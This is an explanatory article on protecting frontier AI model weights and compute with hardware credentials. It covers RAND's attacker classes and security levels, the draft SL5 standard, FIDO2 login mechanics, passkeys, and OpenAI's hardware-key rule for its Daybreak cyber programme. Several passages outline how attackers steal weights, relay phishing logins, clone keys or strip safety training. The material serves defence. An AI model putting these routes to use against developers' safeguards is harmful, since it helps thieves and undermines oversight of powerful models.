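# Hardware-gated access to frontier AI compute and model weights

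## What is a hardware gate, and what is it meant to protect?

A hardware gate is an access control that admits only a person or machine that has a particular physical object. The object may be a security key, a staff badge, a card locked in a safe, or a chip with a secret built in by its manufacturer. Such an object is called a hardware credential. It holds a secret that should never leave it, and uses that secret to prove the identity of the person or machine requesting access.

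Offices and banks have used hardware gates for decades. In frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), the gates protect compute and model weights. Compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run models, and the data centres that house them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds a copy can run the model without its developer.

### Using a model and holding it

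Most people use frontier models only as a hosted service. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access at any time. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer after receiving an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using them (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic promised to start restoring access on 1 July, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

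Nothing comparable works on a copy of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can run and modify it on their own machines, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Theft has the same result without the developer's consent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two. It cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

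Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which is far greater than the cost of running it. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). These figures are from 2024, but the argument depends on the ratio between them, not the exact amounts. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, adds that a thief can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

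Weights are also easier to put behind a gate than most of what an AI company owns. A frontier model's file runs to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is hard to make unnoticed, and most staff who use the model never need to read the whole file. Research know-how has neither property, and badges and keys do little to stop an engineer from remembering it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a new training technique can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen. They rate some such techniques as strategically more valuable than any single model, because a technique can improve successive generations of models, whereas a stolen weight file provides one model, ready to run.

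### Four gates

The login is the first gate an outsider meets. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes how, since April 2026, developers have kept some of their most powerful models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, behind vetted-access programmes. The hardware credential at this gate is the security key, a small device that the user plugs into a USB port or taps against a phone. Someone who gets past the login can use the model but does not hold its weights. This separation is imperfect because an attacker may be able to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers, and RAND's list of attacks includes two such methods, model extraction and distillation.

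The next gate is the door of the building. The credential is a badge, a card or fob that a reader checks before the door unlocks, and it is meant to keep unauthorised people from physically reaching the chips and storage. RAND lists seven kinds of unauthorised physical access, more than in any other category. They range from planting a small device near the equipment to armed break-in and military takeover, and a badge reader clearly protects against only a few of them.

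A separate gate controls staff access to the weights, since most people with a badge don't need to touch the model file. A security key can guard this gate too. For the most serious operations, a company can split a cryptographic key into shares and give them to two custodians, so that neither can act alone. This kind of rule is called dual authorization when technology enforces it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be able to pass this gate. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others said such a cut is unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. To resolve this, RAND suggests letting staff work with the weights only through narrow software interfaces that make copying difficult.

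The last credential is the chip's own permission to run, which no person carries. The manufacturer builds a secret into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign statements about its identity and the software it is running, a procedure called device attestation. A system that holds encrypted weights can then withhold them from any chip that fails the check. Under some proposals, a chip would stop working altogether without a current permit.

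A visitor would meet the gates in this order, but an attacker has no reason to follow it. An attacker who finds a flaw in software on the company's network may reach the weights without logging in to the public service or going near the building. RAND warns that a single less secure copy of the weights is enough to lose them, even where security is otherwise comprehensive.

### What a credential proves

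All four gates combine authentication, which establishes who or what is requesting access, with authorisation, which determines what that person or machine may do. In the June shutdown, authentication could not supply the information that authorisation required. The order barred foreign nationals, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everybody. Security keys alone would not have helped, because a key shows only that the same credential is being used again. It can establish its owner's nationality only if somebody checked a passport when issuing or registering it.

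Security engineers sort the evidence used in authentication into three factors: something a person knows (a password or PIN), something the person holds (a key or badge), and something inherent to the person (a fingerprint or face). Someone can copy a password without its owner noticing, but the owner of a stolen badge will eventually notice that it is missing. A fingerprint is hard to lose but can't be replaced. Multifactor authentication requires at least two of these factors, so a security key that also requires a PIN qualifies, but a password plus a memorable date does not.

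Another weakness of a password is that its owner must hand it over to use it. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The credential generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays inside it and a public key that anyone may see. It uses the private key to produce a digital signature on a message, and anyone can use the public key to check the signature but not to forge one.

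A login by challenge and response puts the pair to work. The server sends a number it has never used before, the credential signs it, and the server checks the result. A toy example in the RSA signature scheme shows the arithmetic:

- The public key is the pair 33 and 3, which the server has on file. The private key is 7.
- The server sends the challenge 5.
- The credential computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 14.
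- The server computes 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, the number it sent, so the signature is good.

The private key was never sent. An eavesdropper who recorded the 14 gains nothing, because the next challenge will be a different number. With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, 7. Real keys use numbers far too large for any publicly known method to break in practice. Most security keys use a different kind of arithmetic (elliptic curves), but the private key still answers the challenge and the public key still checks the answer.

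A hardware gate depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard to solve. *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, reports that the US National Security Agency said unspecified discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement with other US officials, the agency described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Because the discoveries are unspecified, it is hard to say whether they affect the kind of signatures that hardware credentials make.

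Even if the cryptography is unbroken, a valid signature proves only that the credential was used in this exchange, not who used it or what they intend to do next.

### RAND's attackers and levels

How strong a gate needs to be depends on who is attacking it. RAND's 2024 study gave the field a common scale for comparing attackers, based on published evidence and interviews with about thirty experts in national security, the security industry and the AI companies. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance towards stealing weights, in nine categories. A security key helps most directly with one category, compromised credentials, which has four vectors, including deceiving staff and cracking passwords. Much of the list has nothing to do with credentials; other categories include unauthorised code, supply chains and human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted job candidates).

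The study then defines five classes of attacker by the resources available to them for a single operation, and five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the corresponding class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions in full; the table condenses them and adds access measures that RAND introduces at each level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Access measures added |
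|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication of any kind |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Hardware security keys for sensitive work with weights; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Approval by more than one person |
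| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Confidential computing (running the model in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator should not be able to read) |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

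RAND counts hardware keys among the basic protections at SL2, one of its lower security levels, and states that the SL2 threat model excludes insiders. A key that stops a lone professional with $10,000 may do nothing against an employee who carries a valid one.

To decide which security level each defence belonged in, RAND had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with SL1 protections. RAND then generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack. Feasibility can vary widely between classes. For example, according to RAND's press release for the study (2024), an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a chance of more than 80 percent.

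These are judgements and not measurements, and RAND calls its scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about SL1 and SL2. Higher up they did not agree even roughly. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. (As for where developers stand, the same Reuters story cites a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed people, that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.)

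RAND assumes that a strong attacker will already have a way through some security layers, so it does not rely on a single gate at the higher security levels. It asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND said it intended all this as guidance, not as a compliance standard. More detailed documents have followed, including RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, which turns the middle level into 262 specific controls. RAND considers it feasible to put them in place within six to twelve months.

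### The draft SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the main text on the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5). Its six named authors are Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a contributor listed only as Guy. All belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, gives their roles. Reiner is chief executive of the institute, which is a think tank. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

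The document is nonbinding and marked as a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). The acknowledgments list security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement. The draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It leaves some questions open, including whether a private company can vet its own people well enough without government help.

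The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and fills in its blanks. For instance, NIST's control on dual authorization leaves each organisation to name the actions that need two people, and the draft fills this in with operations on protected models and on the cryptographic keys that guard them. Companies that already follow the catalogue can quickly see what is new. The draft also introduces its own terms for protected areas. A Weight Enclave is an isolated network segment for the systems that touch protected weights, and a Red Zone is the hardened area that must contain every system able to reach protected information.

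The draft assumes RAND's highest class of attacker, unchanged: the equivalent of about 1,000 experts working for several years with up to $1 billion. To explain why a state might spend that much, the draft describes its main use case, a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for making further discoveries than for serving customers. An attacker this capable can target the credential as well as the person carrying it. The draft notes that the threat models of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, which is a serious omission if the chip is meant to serve as the gate.

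The draft also covers more than RAND's study, which was limited to the theft or copying of weights. Thiergart and colleagues add research, software, and the data going into and out of the models, and they want all of it to stay secret, intact, and available. These aims can conflict. RAND's SL5 benchmark bars any back-up route for recovering a lost cryptographic key, because a thief could use it. Under that rule, if custodians lose a key that encrypts the weights, their company may permanently lose access to them.

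## How does a security key prove who is logging in?

In the challenge-and-response login from the RSA example above, the signature doesn't record which website the user was looking at. An impostor could take a challenge from the real site, pass it to the user and send back a genuine signature. FIDO2, the set of open standards behind today's security keys, prevents this by including the website's address in what the key signs.

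FIDO2 consists of two specifications. WebAuthn, a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), covers the exchange between a website and the browser. Its first version dates from March 2019 and the current one, Level 3, from 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. CTAP, from an industry association called the FIDO Alliance, covers the exchange between the browser and the key.

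### Registering a key

Suppose a user who already has an account at example.com adds a security key to it. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out the messages:

1. The server generates a random challenge of at least 16 bytes. It sends this to the browser with an identifier for the account and a list of the signature schemes it accepts.
2. The browser settles the relying-party identifier, or RP ID, which is the domain the new credential will belong to. ("Relying party" is the specification's name for the service.) A page may claim its own domain or a parent of it, so a page at login.example.com can choose login.example.com or example.com. It can't choose com, which it shares with millions of strangers.
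3. The browser writes the client data, a short text containing the type of request, the challenge and the page's origin (the first part of its address, such as https://login.example.com). It then computes the SHA-256 hash of the text, a 32-byte digest. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
4. The browser sends the digest and the RP ID to the key. The command for this is authenticatorMakeCredential, one of those defined in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Client to Authenticator Protocol v2.3* (2025).
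5. The user touches the key. The key generates a new key pair, ties it permanently to the RP ID, and returns the public key with a credential ID, a label for finding the pair again.
6. The browser forwards these to the server along with the client data. The server checks that the challenge and origin are the ones it expects and files the public key under the user's account.

The security key generates a new pair of public and private keys for each account, and the server stores only the public key. A thief who copies the server's database therefore gets no private keys, and two services that compare their records find no public keys in common.

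A cheap security key has little memory, which would limit the number of accounts it could serve. Many designs avoid this limit by encrypting each account's private key with a secret that only the device has, and using the result as the credential ID. The server stores this ID and sends it back at each login, and the device decrypts it to recover the private key. The private key does leave the device, but only in a form that no other device can read.

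The security of every later login depends on registering the key without interference. W3C warns that an attacker who controls the exchange during registration, for example through malicious code in the service's own page, can substitute their own public key. The attacker would then have to interfere with every later login too, because any login that reached the server unaltered would fail and might reveal the attack.

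### Logging in

At login the server sends a new challenge, usually with the credential IDs it has on file for the account. The browser writes new client data, hashes it, and passes the digest and the RP ID to the key with the command authenticatorGetAssertion. The key looks for a credential with exactly this RP ID. If it finds one, it waits for a touch and then computes:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData || SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

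The two bars mean that the key joins the two pieces end to end. The authenticator data is a record that the key writes itself, and clientDataJSON is the client data in a common text format. In an ordinary login the key signs 69 bytes:

| Part of the signed message | Length | Written by | What the server can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the RP ID | 32 bytes | Key | The credential belongs to this service |
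| Flags | 1 byte | Key | Whether someone touched the key, and whether the key checked a PIN or fingerprint |
| Signature counter | 4 bytes | Key | Whether a copy of the key may be in use |
| Hash of the client data | 32 bytes | Browser | The challenge is fresh and the page had the right address |

The server receives the client data as readable text. It checks the challenge and the origin, hashes the text, appends the hash to the authenticator data, and uses the stored public key to check the signature on the result.

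Two of the flags concern the user. The user-presence flag means that somebody touched the key or made a similar gesture, which stops software on the computer from using the key silently. The user-verification flag means that the key also checked a PIN or fingerprint. The key reports only the result, so the service never receives the PIN. Most security keys have no keypad, so the user types the PIN on the computer, as described in an earlier draft of CTAP (FIDO Alliance, 2020). Malware on the computer could record the PIN, but an attacker would also need the key to use it.

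A service that wants the key to count as two factors has to explicitly require user verification, such as a PIN. In W3C's procedure, the server always checks the presence flag at login, but it checks the verification flag only if user verification is required. Otherwise, anybody who picks up the key and touches it may be able to log in. Even the verification flag doesn't identify the person, so the server can't distinguish between two colleagues who share a key and its PIN.

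The counter goes up with every signature so that the server can detect copied keys. Suppose an attacker clones a key when its counter is at 57. The attacker logs in with the clone, which sends 58, and the server accepts it. When the owner next logs in, the genuine key also sends 58, and the server detects that the number has not risen. The warning can therefore come after the attacker has logged in. W3C treats a mismatch as a sign of cloning, not proof, because a faulty key can also cause one, and it leaves the response to the service. Some authenticators have no counter and always send zero.

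### A look-alike site

Signing the address helps when an attacker relays a real login page. Suppose the attacker registers examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and copies the login page of example.com. In *Security Keys* (2016), which presented U2F, the forerunner of FIDO2, Lang, Czeskis and their colleagues at Google assume that most users will fall for such a page.

An attacker with a fake page can get past a password and a one-time code. The user types the password into the fake page, and the attacker's server immediately enters it at the real site. The real site texts a code, say 482913, to the user's phone. The user types the code into the fake page too, and the attacker's server passes it on within seconds. The code matches the one the real site sent, so the site logs the attacker in. The site can't detect the relay because the code is the same whichever page the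 user types it into. Attackers were already getting past codes a decade ago. Lang and colleagues cite a 2015 Citizen Lab report on phishing from Iran aimed at accounts with two-factor authentication.

Now suppose the same user has a security key. The attacker's server starts a login at example.com, receives a challenge, and passes it to the user's browser through the fake page. To get a signature, the fake page has to name an RP ID:

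- If it names example.com, the browser compares this with the address of the page it has loaded and rejects the request. The key receives nothing.
- If it names examp1e.com, the browser allows the request. The key finds no credential for that domain and returns an error.
- If the user once registered the key at the fake site, the key does sign, but with the private key it made for that site. The real server has no matching public key on file.
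- If a faulty key ignored the RP ID and signed with the right private key, the client data would still contain the origin https://login.examp1e.com, and the real server would reject it. Should the attacker edit the text, its hash would change and the signature would no longer match.

None of this requires the user to notice the misspelt address. *On Security Tokens* (Schneier, 2019) quotes Google's Mark Risher as saying that "the *site* has to prove itself to the key," which is slightly too simple because the key cannot check an address itself. It depends on the browser, which in turn depends on the certificate that a site presents when it sets up an encrypted connection.

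Because of this dependence, origin binding (tying each signature to a web address) fails against an attacker who controls the browser and can therefore supply any address. It can also fail against one who gets malicious code onto the genuine site, which according to W3C can invalidate every guarantee the standard offers. A forged certificate for example.com would also defeat it, because the browser would report the correct address while talking to the attacker. Lang and colleagues had this case in mind when they listed, among their attackers, a nation-state that intercepts all traffic crossing its borders. Their design let the browser add an identifier of its encrypted connection to the client data, so that a server could detect an intermediary. W3C's current list of server checks doesn't include checking this identifier. Even a perfect login doesn't protect the session token, the data that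 keeps the user logged in afterwards.

Level 3 also relaxes the rule about domains. A company with several domains can publish a list of them at a fixed address on its main domain, and browsers will let the listed sites use the main site's credentials. A look-alike site can't add itself, because the list is on the real domain. But the company has to protect every domain on the list, since an attacker who takes over one of them can request signatures.

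### Synced passkeys, hardware-backed passkeys and smart cards

The W3C standard lets a USB device, a protected chip in a laptop or phone, or ordinary software act as the key. Login credentials of this kind are commonly called passkeys, and the FIDO Alliance counts three billion in use.

The user's software copies a synced passkey between devices, usually through a cloud account, so a broken phone doesn't lock the user out. A hardware-backed passkey stays in the device that created it, so its owner needs a second registered key as a spare. Both include the website's address in the signature, so both defeat the look-alike site described above. However, an attacker who takes over the syncing account may obtain the synced passkeys from anywhere in the world, whereas a hardware-backed passkey has to be stolen or physically attacked. A user can also give a colleague a copy of some synced passkeys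 and keep the original, but can't use a hardware key while a colleague is borrowing it.

The distinction now affects access to AI models. OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber access programme to use a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

The US government has long issued smart cards to its staff as hardware credentials. Federal employees and contractors carry the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, and military personnel and other Defense Department staff carry the Common Access Card (CAC). A chip in the card holds a private key for logging in, and a PIN unlocks it. The card also holds a certificate in which a government authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to a named person. Any system that trusts the authority can therefore recognise the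 cardholder without registering the card first, and the authority can revoke the card for all such systems at once.

Smart cards can also resist phishing. When a card is used to log in to a website, it typically signs a record of how the browser and the server set up their encrypted connection, including the server's certificate. A signature made for a fake site's connection is therefore not valid for the real site's. Lang and colleagues say such cards didn't spread to the public because they need a reader and sometimes special software, and because a user who picks the wrong certificate reveals their identity to a site that shouldn't have it. For a government or an AI company that wants to know exactly which employee is logging in, a certificate that names its holder is an advantage.

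The US standards institute NIST compares such credentials using three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3, currently defined in SP 800-63B-4 (July 2025). The levels measure how confident a service can be that the person logging in controls the credential registered to the account. They are separate from RAND's security levels, which describe a whole organisation's defences.

AAL1 accepts a single factor. AAL2 requires two. NIST also requires services at this level to offer a phishing-resistant option, but they don't have to make users choose it, so a user with a password and a one-time code can still log in. AAL3 requires two factors, phishing resistance and a private key that can't be exported from the device. The export restriction excludes synced passkeys, because copying a key to another device means exporting it.

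| Credential | Resists a look-alike site? | Can its secret be copied? | Highest NIST level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and one-time code | No | Yes, the user can type both into any page | AAL2 |
| Synced passkey | Yes | Yes, by design | AAL2 |
| Hardware-backed passkey, with PIN or fingerprint | Yes | Not by any intended route | AAL3, if the device meets NIST's other requirements |
| PIV card or CAC, with PIN | Yes, when it signs the connection record | Not by any intended route | AAL3 |

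Even at AAL3, somebody has to check the person's identity before registration. An agency verifies an applicant's identity and checks their background before issuing a PIV card, but when someone registers a security key bought in a shop, the service has to verify who they are.

### How a service recognises a hardware key

A service that wants to accept only hardware keys has to tell them apart from software that follows the same protocol. It can't rely on the flags and model number in the authenticator data, because software can set these to any value. One flag indicates whether a credential may ever be copied to another device, and another indicates whether a copy currently exists. The model number, a 128-bit value called the AAGUID, is sent at registration and is shared by all keys of the same make and model. An emulator running on a laptop could label its passkey as uncopyable and send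 the AAGUID of a well-known security key.

Device attestation provides better evidence. The manufacturer puts a second private key, the attestation key, into every device, along with a certificate for it. During registration, the device uses this key to sign the new public key, the model number and the hash of the client data. The service then checks that the signature is valid, that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts, and that the model is one it accepts. The emulator fails these checks because its author has no attestation key that the manufacturer has certified. It can instead sign with the new credential's own private key, which W3C calls self attestation, or send no attestation, but W3C notes that neither gives the service any guarantee about the device.

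Services can look up certificates and models in the FIDO Alliance's Metadata Service, a directory of authenticators. A listed product may not be hardware. The FIDO Alliance announces on its site that the directory now includes passkeys from Dashlane, a password manager, so a service has to check a product's entry to see how it stores its keys.

The service must trust that the manufacturer designed the device so private keys can't get out, and that it has kept its own certificate-signing keys safe. If a flaw exposes attestation keys, the manufacturer must revoke the certificates and may have to load new keys into devices that customers already own. W3C says that if the manufacturer can't replace the keys, services may have no way to trust those devices' attestations again.

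To protect users' privacy, manufacturers usually give the same attestation key to a whole batch of devices. Lang and colleagues chose this arrangement partly because it lets a service block a flawed batch all at once. But an attacker who extracts the key from one device can make software look like any device in the batch, and revoking the key affects every honest owner.

A device sends its attestation only at registration, so later logins contain no new evidence about the hardware. The service infers that the private key is still inside the device because the device model is supposed to make extraction impossible. W3C adds that an attestation proves only that some genuine device made the credential, not that it was the device the user meant to register. An attacker who interferes with registration can therefore register a different genuine key of the same model. A company can avoid most of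 this risk by handing keys to employees in person and registering them on the spot.

### Google's studies and later evidence

Lang and colleagues describe how Google moved more than 50,000 employees from one-time codes to security keys over about two years. In the period they examined, 3 percent of logins with codes failed, compared with none with keys. Logging in with keys was also faster, and the support organisation estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. Google gave each employee two keys on average, one per computer, and judged the extra hardware worth its cost.

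Google did not assign the methods at random, and the login times come from a two-day period, which would overrepresent people who log in often. Most employees had a tiny key that stayed in the USB port, so they didn't have to look for it. A user who keeps the key in a drawer would probably save less time. Lang and colleagues write that the security benefit consists of attacks that did not happen and is therefore hard to quantify, and they report no count of attacks before and after the change. The paper supports the claim that a large company can use keys without slowing its staff down, but it does not measure how keys perform against attacks by a state.

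Three years later, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) reported attack counts based on Google's records. When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for extra proof, such as a code or the answer to a personal question. The study examined fourteen kinds of these challenges in more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts by bots, phishers and attackers who had picked a particular victim. Challenges based on knowledge stopped as few as 10 percent of the attempts that began with phishing.

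Google gave figures for two stronger challenges in a post that Tsai (2019), in *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?*, quotes:

| Challenge | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Both challenges did worst against attackers who targeted one person. Help Net Security's *How effective are login challenges at preventing Google account takeovers?* reports that Google considered physical security keys the strongest phishing protection then available.

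In the same study, Doerfler and colleagues found that in a sample of 1.2 million users, the challenges led 52 percent of legitimate users to fail to sign in at first, although 97 percent soon got into their accounts. In a separate Google experiment, 38 percent of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it. Users can also leave a security key at home, so services that require one should expect some of the same trouble.

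These percentages are weak evidence about state attackers. "Targeted" covers anyone who picked a victim, including criminals for hire, and the count can't include intrusions that nobody recognised. A state can also try repeatedly. If every attempt against the phone prompt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the victim, but a defence that stops 90 percent of attacks is much less likely than that to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

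There is less recent evidence on outcomes. *Security Friction Quotient for Zero Trust Identity Policy with Empirical Validation* (2025), a preprint that mainly simulates login policies, includes a twelve-week deployment of passkeys to 1,200 users. No accounts were taken over, and helpdesk requests fell from 12.8 to 0.6 per 100 users a week. The success rate for first login attempts was 98 percent, the same as with passwords.

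The absence of takeovers among the trial's 1,200 users is only limited evidence that security keys prevent them. If each user had independently run a 1 in 400 risk over the twelve weeks, the chance of seeing no takeovers would still be about 5 percent. The trial therefore can't rule out a rate approaching 1 in 400, which would be too high for a company where one compromised account can expose the weights. It also can't show how many takeovers the same people would have had with passwords over the same period, and there may have been none.

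A much larger study, *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026), surveyed the 100,000 most popular websites to measure how many offer passkeys. It did not measure how many attacks passkeys stop, but it cites earlier research that is more relevant here. This includes a formal proof that the WebAuthn protocol resists phishing, credential theft and interception, and a study of real-time phishing in which attackers could no longer relay a login but could still steal the session token afterwards.

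Against a state, the proof is better evidence than the counts from the field, because it does not depend on how much money or patience the attacker has. But it assumes that the browser and the key work as specified, and a state with the budget that RAND assigns to its strongest attackers could try to compromise one of them.

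## Who needs a hardware key to use a frontier model, and what does it cost them?

OpenAI now requires a security key from individuals it has approved to use its models for security work with fewer safeguards. These customers must supply their own keys, whereas Google bought them for its employees. Ordinary use of ChatGPT doesn't require a key.

### From an optional setting to a requirement

The rule grew out of Advanced Account Security, a setting that OpenAI launched on 30 April 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) presents it as an option for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists, elected officials and political dissidents. In the same announcement, OpenAI made the setting compulsory from 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used the "most cyber capable and permissive models". That programme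 gives vetted security workers models that refuse fewer of their requests. Members could comply with a software passkey, so the June rule required phishing-resistant login but not a hardware key.

OpenAI added the hardware requirement on 9 July, when it released its GPT-5.6 models. It gave individual members until 1 September to enable the setting with hardware-backed passkeys (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Anyone who missed the deadline would return to default access, keeping ChatGPT but losing the more permissive models.

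The wording has since become stricter. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, requires "hardware security keys" of all individual accounts in Daybreak, the programme's new name. A help page from around the same time specifies a "FIDO-compliant physical security key". That seems to rule out the protected chip in a laptop, which can hold a hardware-backed passkey but is not a separate key.

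According to more recent help text from OpenAI, individual members can lose their approval if they turn the setting off or if their account has no qualifying hardware key. They keep their account and chats, and can regain access by fixing the problem. Members of Business or Team workspaces, the shared accounts that OpenAI sells to companies, are not exempt.

Daybreak has two tiers: Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen security requests, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI tested both on requests for advanced techniques, such as chaining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the main Red model, completed 95 percent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose flagship, completed 2 percent through Daybreak Blue and 1.5 percent with its ordinary safeguards. Both tiers have the same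 hardware-key requirement, although on this measure a thief would gain far more from a Red account than from a Blue one.

OpenAI requires more than an approved account and a hardware key for full access to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the model can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown security flaws without human oversight. Daybreak customers get a version that handles common defensive tasks but will not develop exploits. Only certain partners can use the most advanced capabilities.

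### What the setting changes

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the help page for the setting, describes the enrolment. The user registers at least two sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices, and saves a set of recovery keys. (These are single-use codes, not devices.) OpenAI then signs the user out everywhere, and from that point the account works differently:

- The password stops working, and so do sign-in codes sent by email or text message.
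- The user can no longer recover the account by email or text message.
- Sessions end sooner, though OpenAI gives no figure for their length.
- OpenAI emails the user about logins, and the user can review active sessions and end them.
- OpenAI does not train its models on the user's conversations.

A user who has lost every sign-in method can enter a recovery key, but the account stays locked for another 48 hours. The delay presumably gives the real owner time to notice if a thief has found the key. OpenAI's support staff can explain the options, but they can't reset the password, remove the setting or add a new sign-in method to restore access.

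These restrictions exist because an attacker will use the easiest way into an account. If a text message could still unlock the account, an attacker who had taken over the victim's phone number wouldn't need the security key. If a support agent could restore access, an attacker could pretend to be a customer who had lost a key.

Daybreak's hardware key requirement may still leave attackers an easier way in. Members need at least one hardware key, but their second sign-in method can be a synced passkey. If that passkey alone opens the restricted models, an attacker who takes over the member's syncing account doesn't need the hardware key. Biometric Update says members must authenticate with the hardware-backed passkey, which would prevent this. However, OpenAI's help text bases approval on whether the account has a qualifying key, and does not clearly require the member to use it at every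 login.

Users can also turn the setting off, which restores the password and email recovery. This makes an ordinary account less secure, but an attacker would gain less by doing it to a Daybreak member's account, because they could lose access to the models they were after.

### Checking the person and checking the key

OpenAI verifies an individual's identity before admitting them to the programme. Biometric Update lists a government ID, the kind of customer checks that banks run, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. A company called Persona does the verification. The hardware key is used later, to protect the approved account at login.

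The identity check and the security key stop different attackers. An impostor with a convincing forged ID could pass the identity check and then register a working security key. The key should stop a phisher who targets an approved member, even if the phisher has convincing forged documents.

An OpenAI help page says the company corrected a technical issue in its identity verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. OpenAI apologised and invited some of these users to reapply, but did not promise to approve them. Security keys on those accounts could not have revealed the problem.

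Failing the identity check may also be worse for an applicant than lacking a key. Anyone without a key can buy one, but OpenAI's verification allows no retries or appeals, and support staff can't override the result.

### Organisations and automated jobs

Organisations with trusted access have been able to comply another way, by attesting that their single sign-on is phishing-resistant. OpenAI offered this option in April and again in May, when it described its access levels for GPT-5.5. With single sign-on, employees log in to their employer's identity service, which then confirms their identity to ChatGPT and other services. This attestation is an assurance from the organisation, unlike device attestation, which is signed by hardware. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned no inspection to confirm that assurance.

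A company whose staff use synced passkeys could honestly give this assurance, because synced passkeys resist phishing. If OpenAI still accepts the assurance on the same terms, it now requires stricter login security from a freelance researcher than from an employee of a large company. OpenAI says organisations go through a separate onboarding process, which may add other requirements. Another, practical reason for the difference is that Advanced Account Security is not available on enterprise-managed accounts, so those employees could not follow the individual rule.

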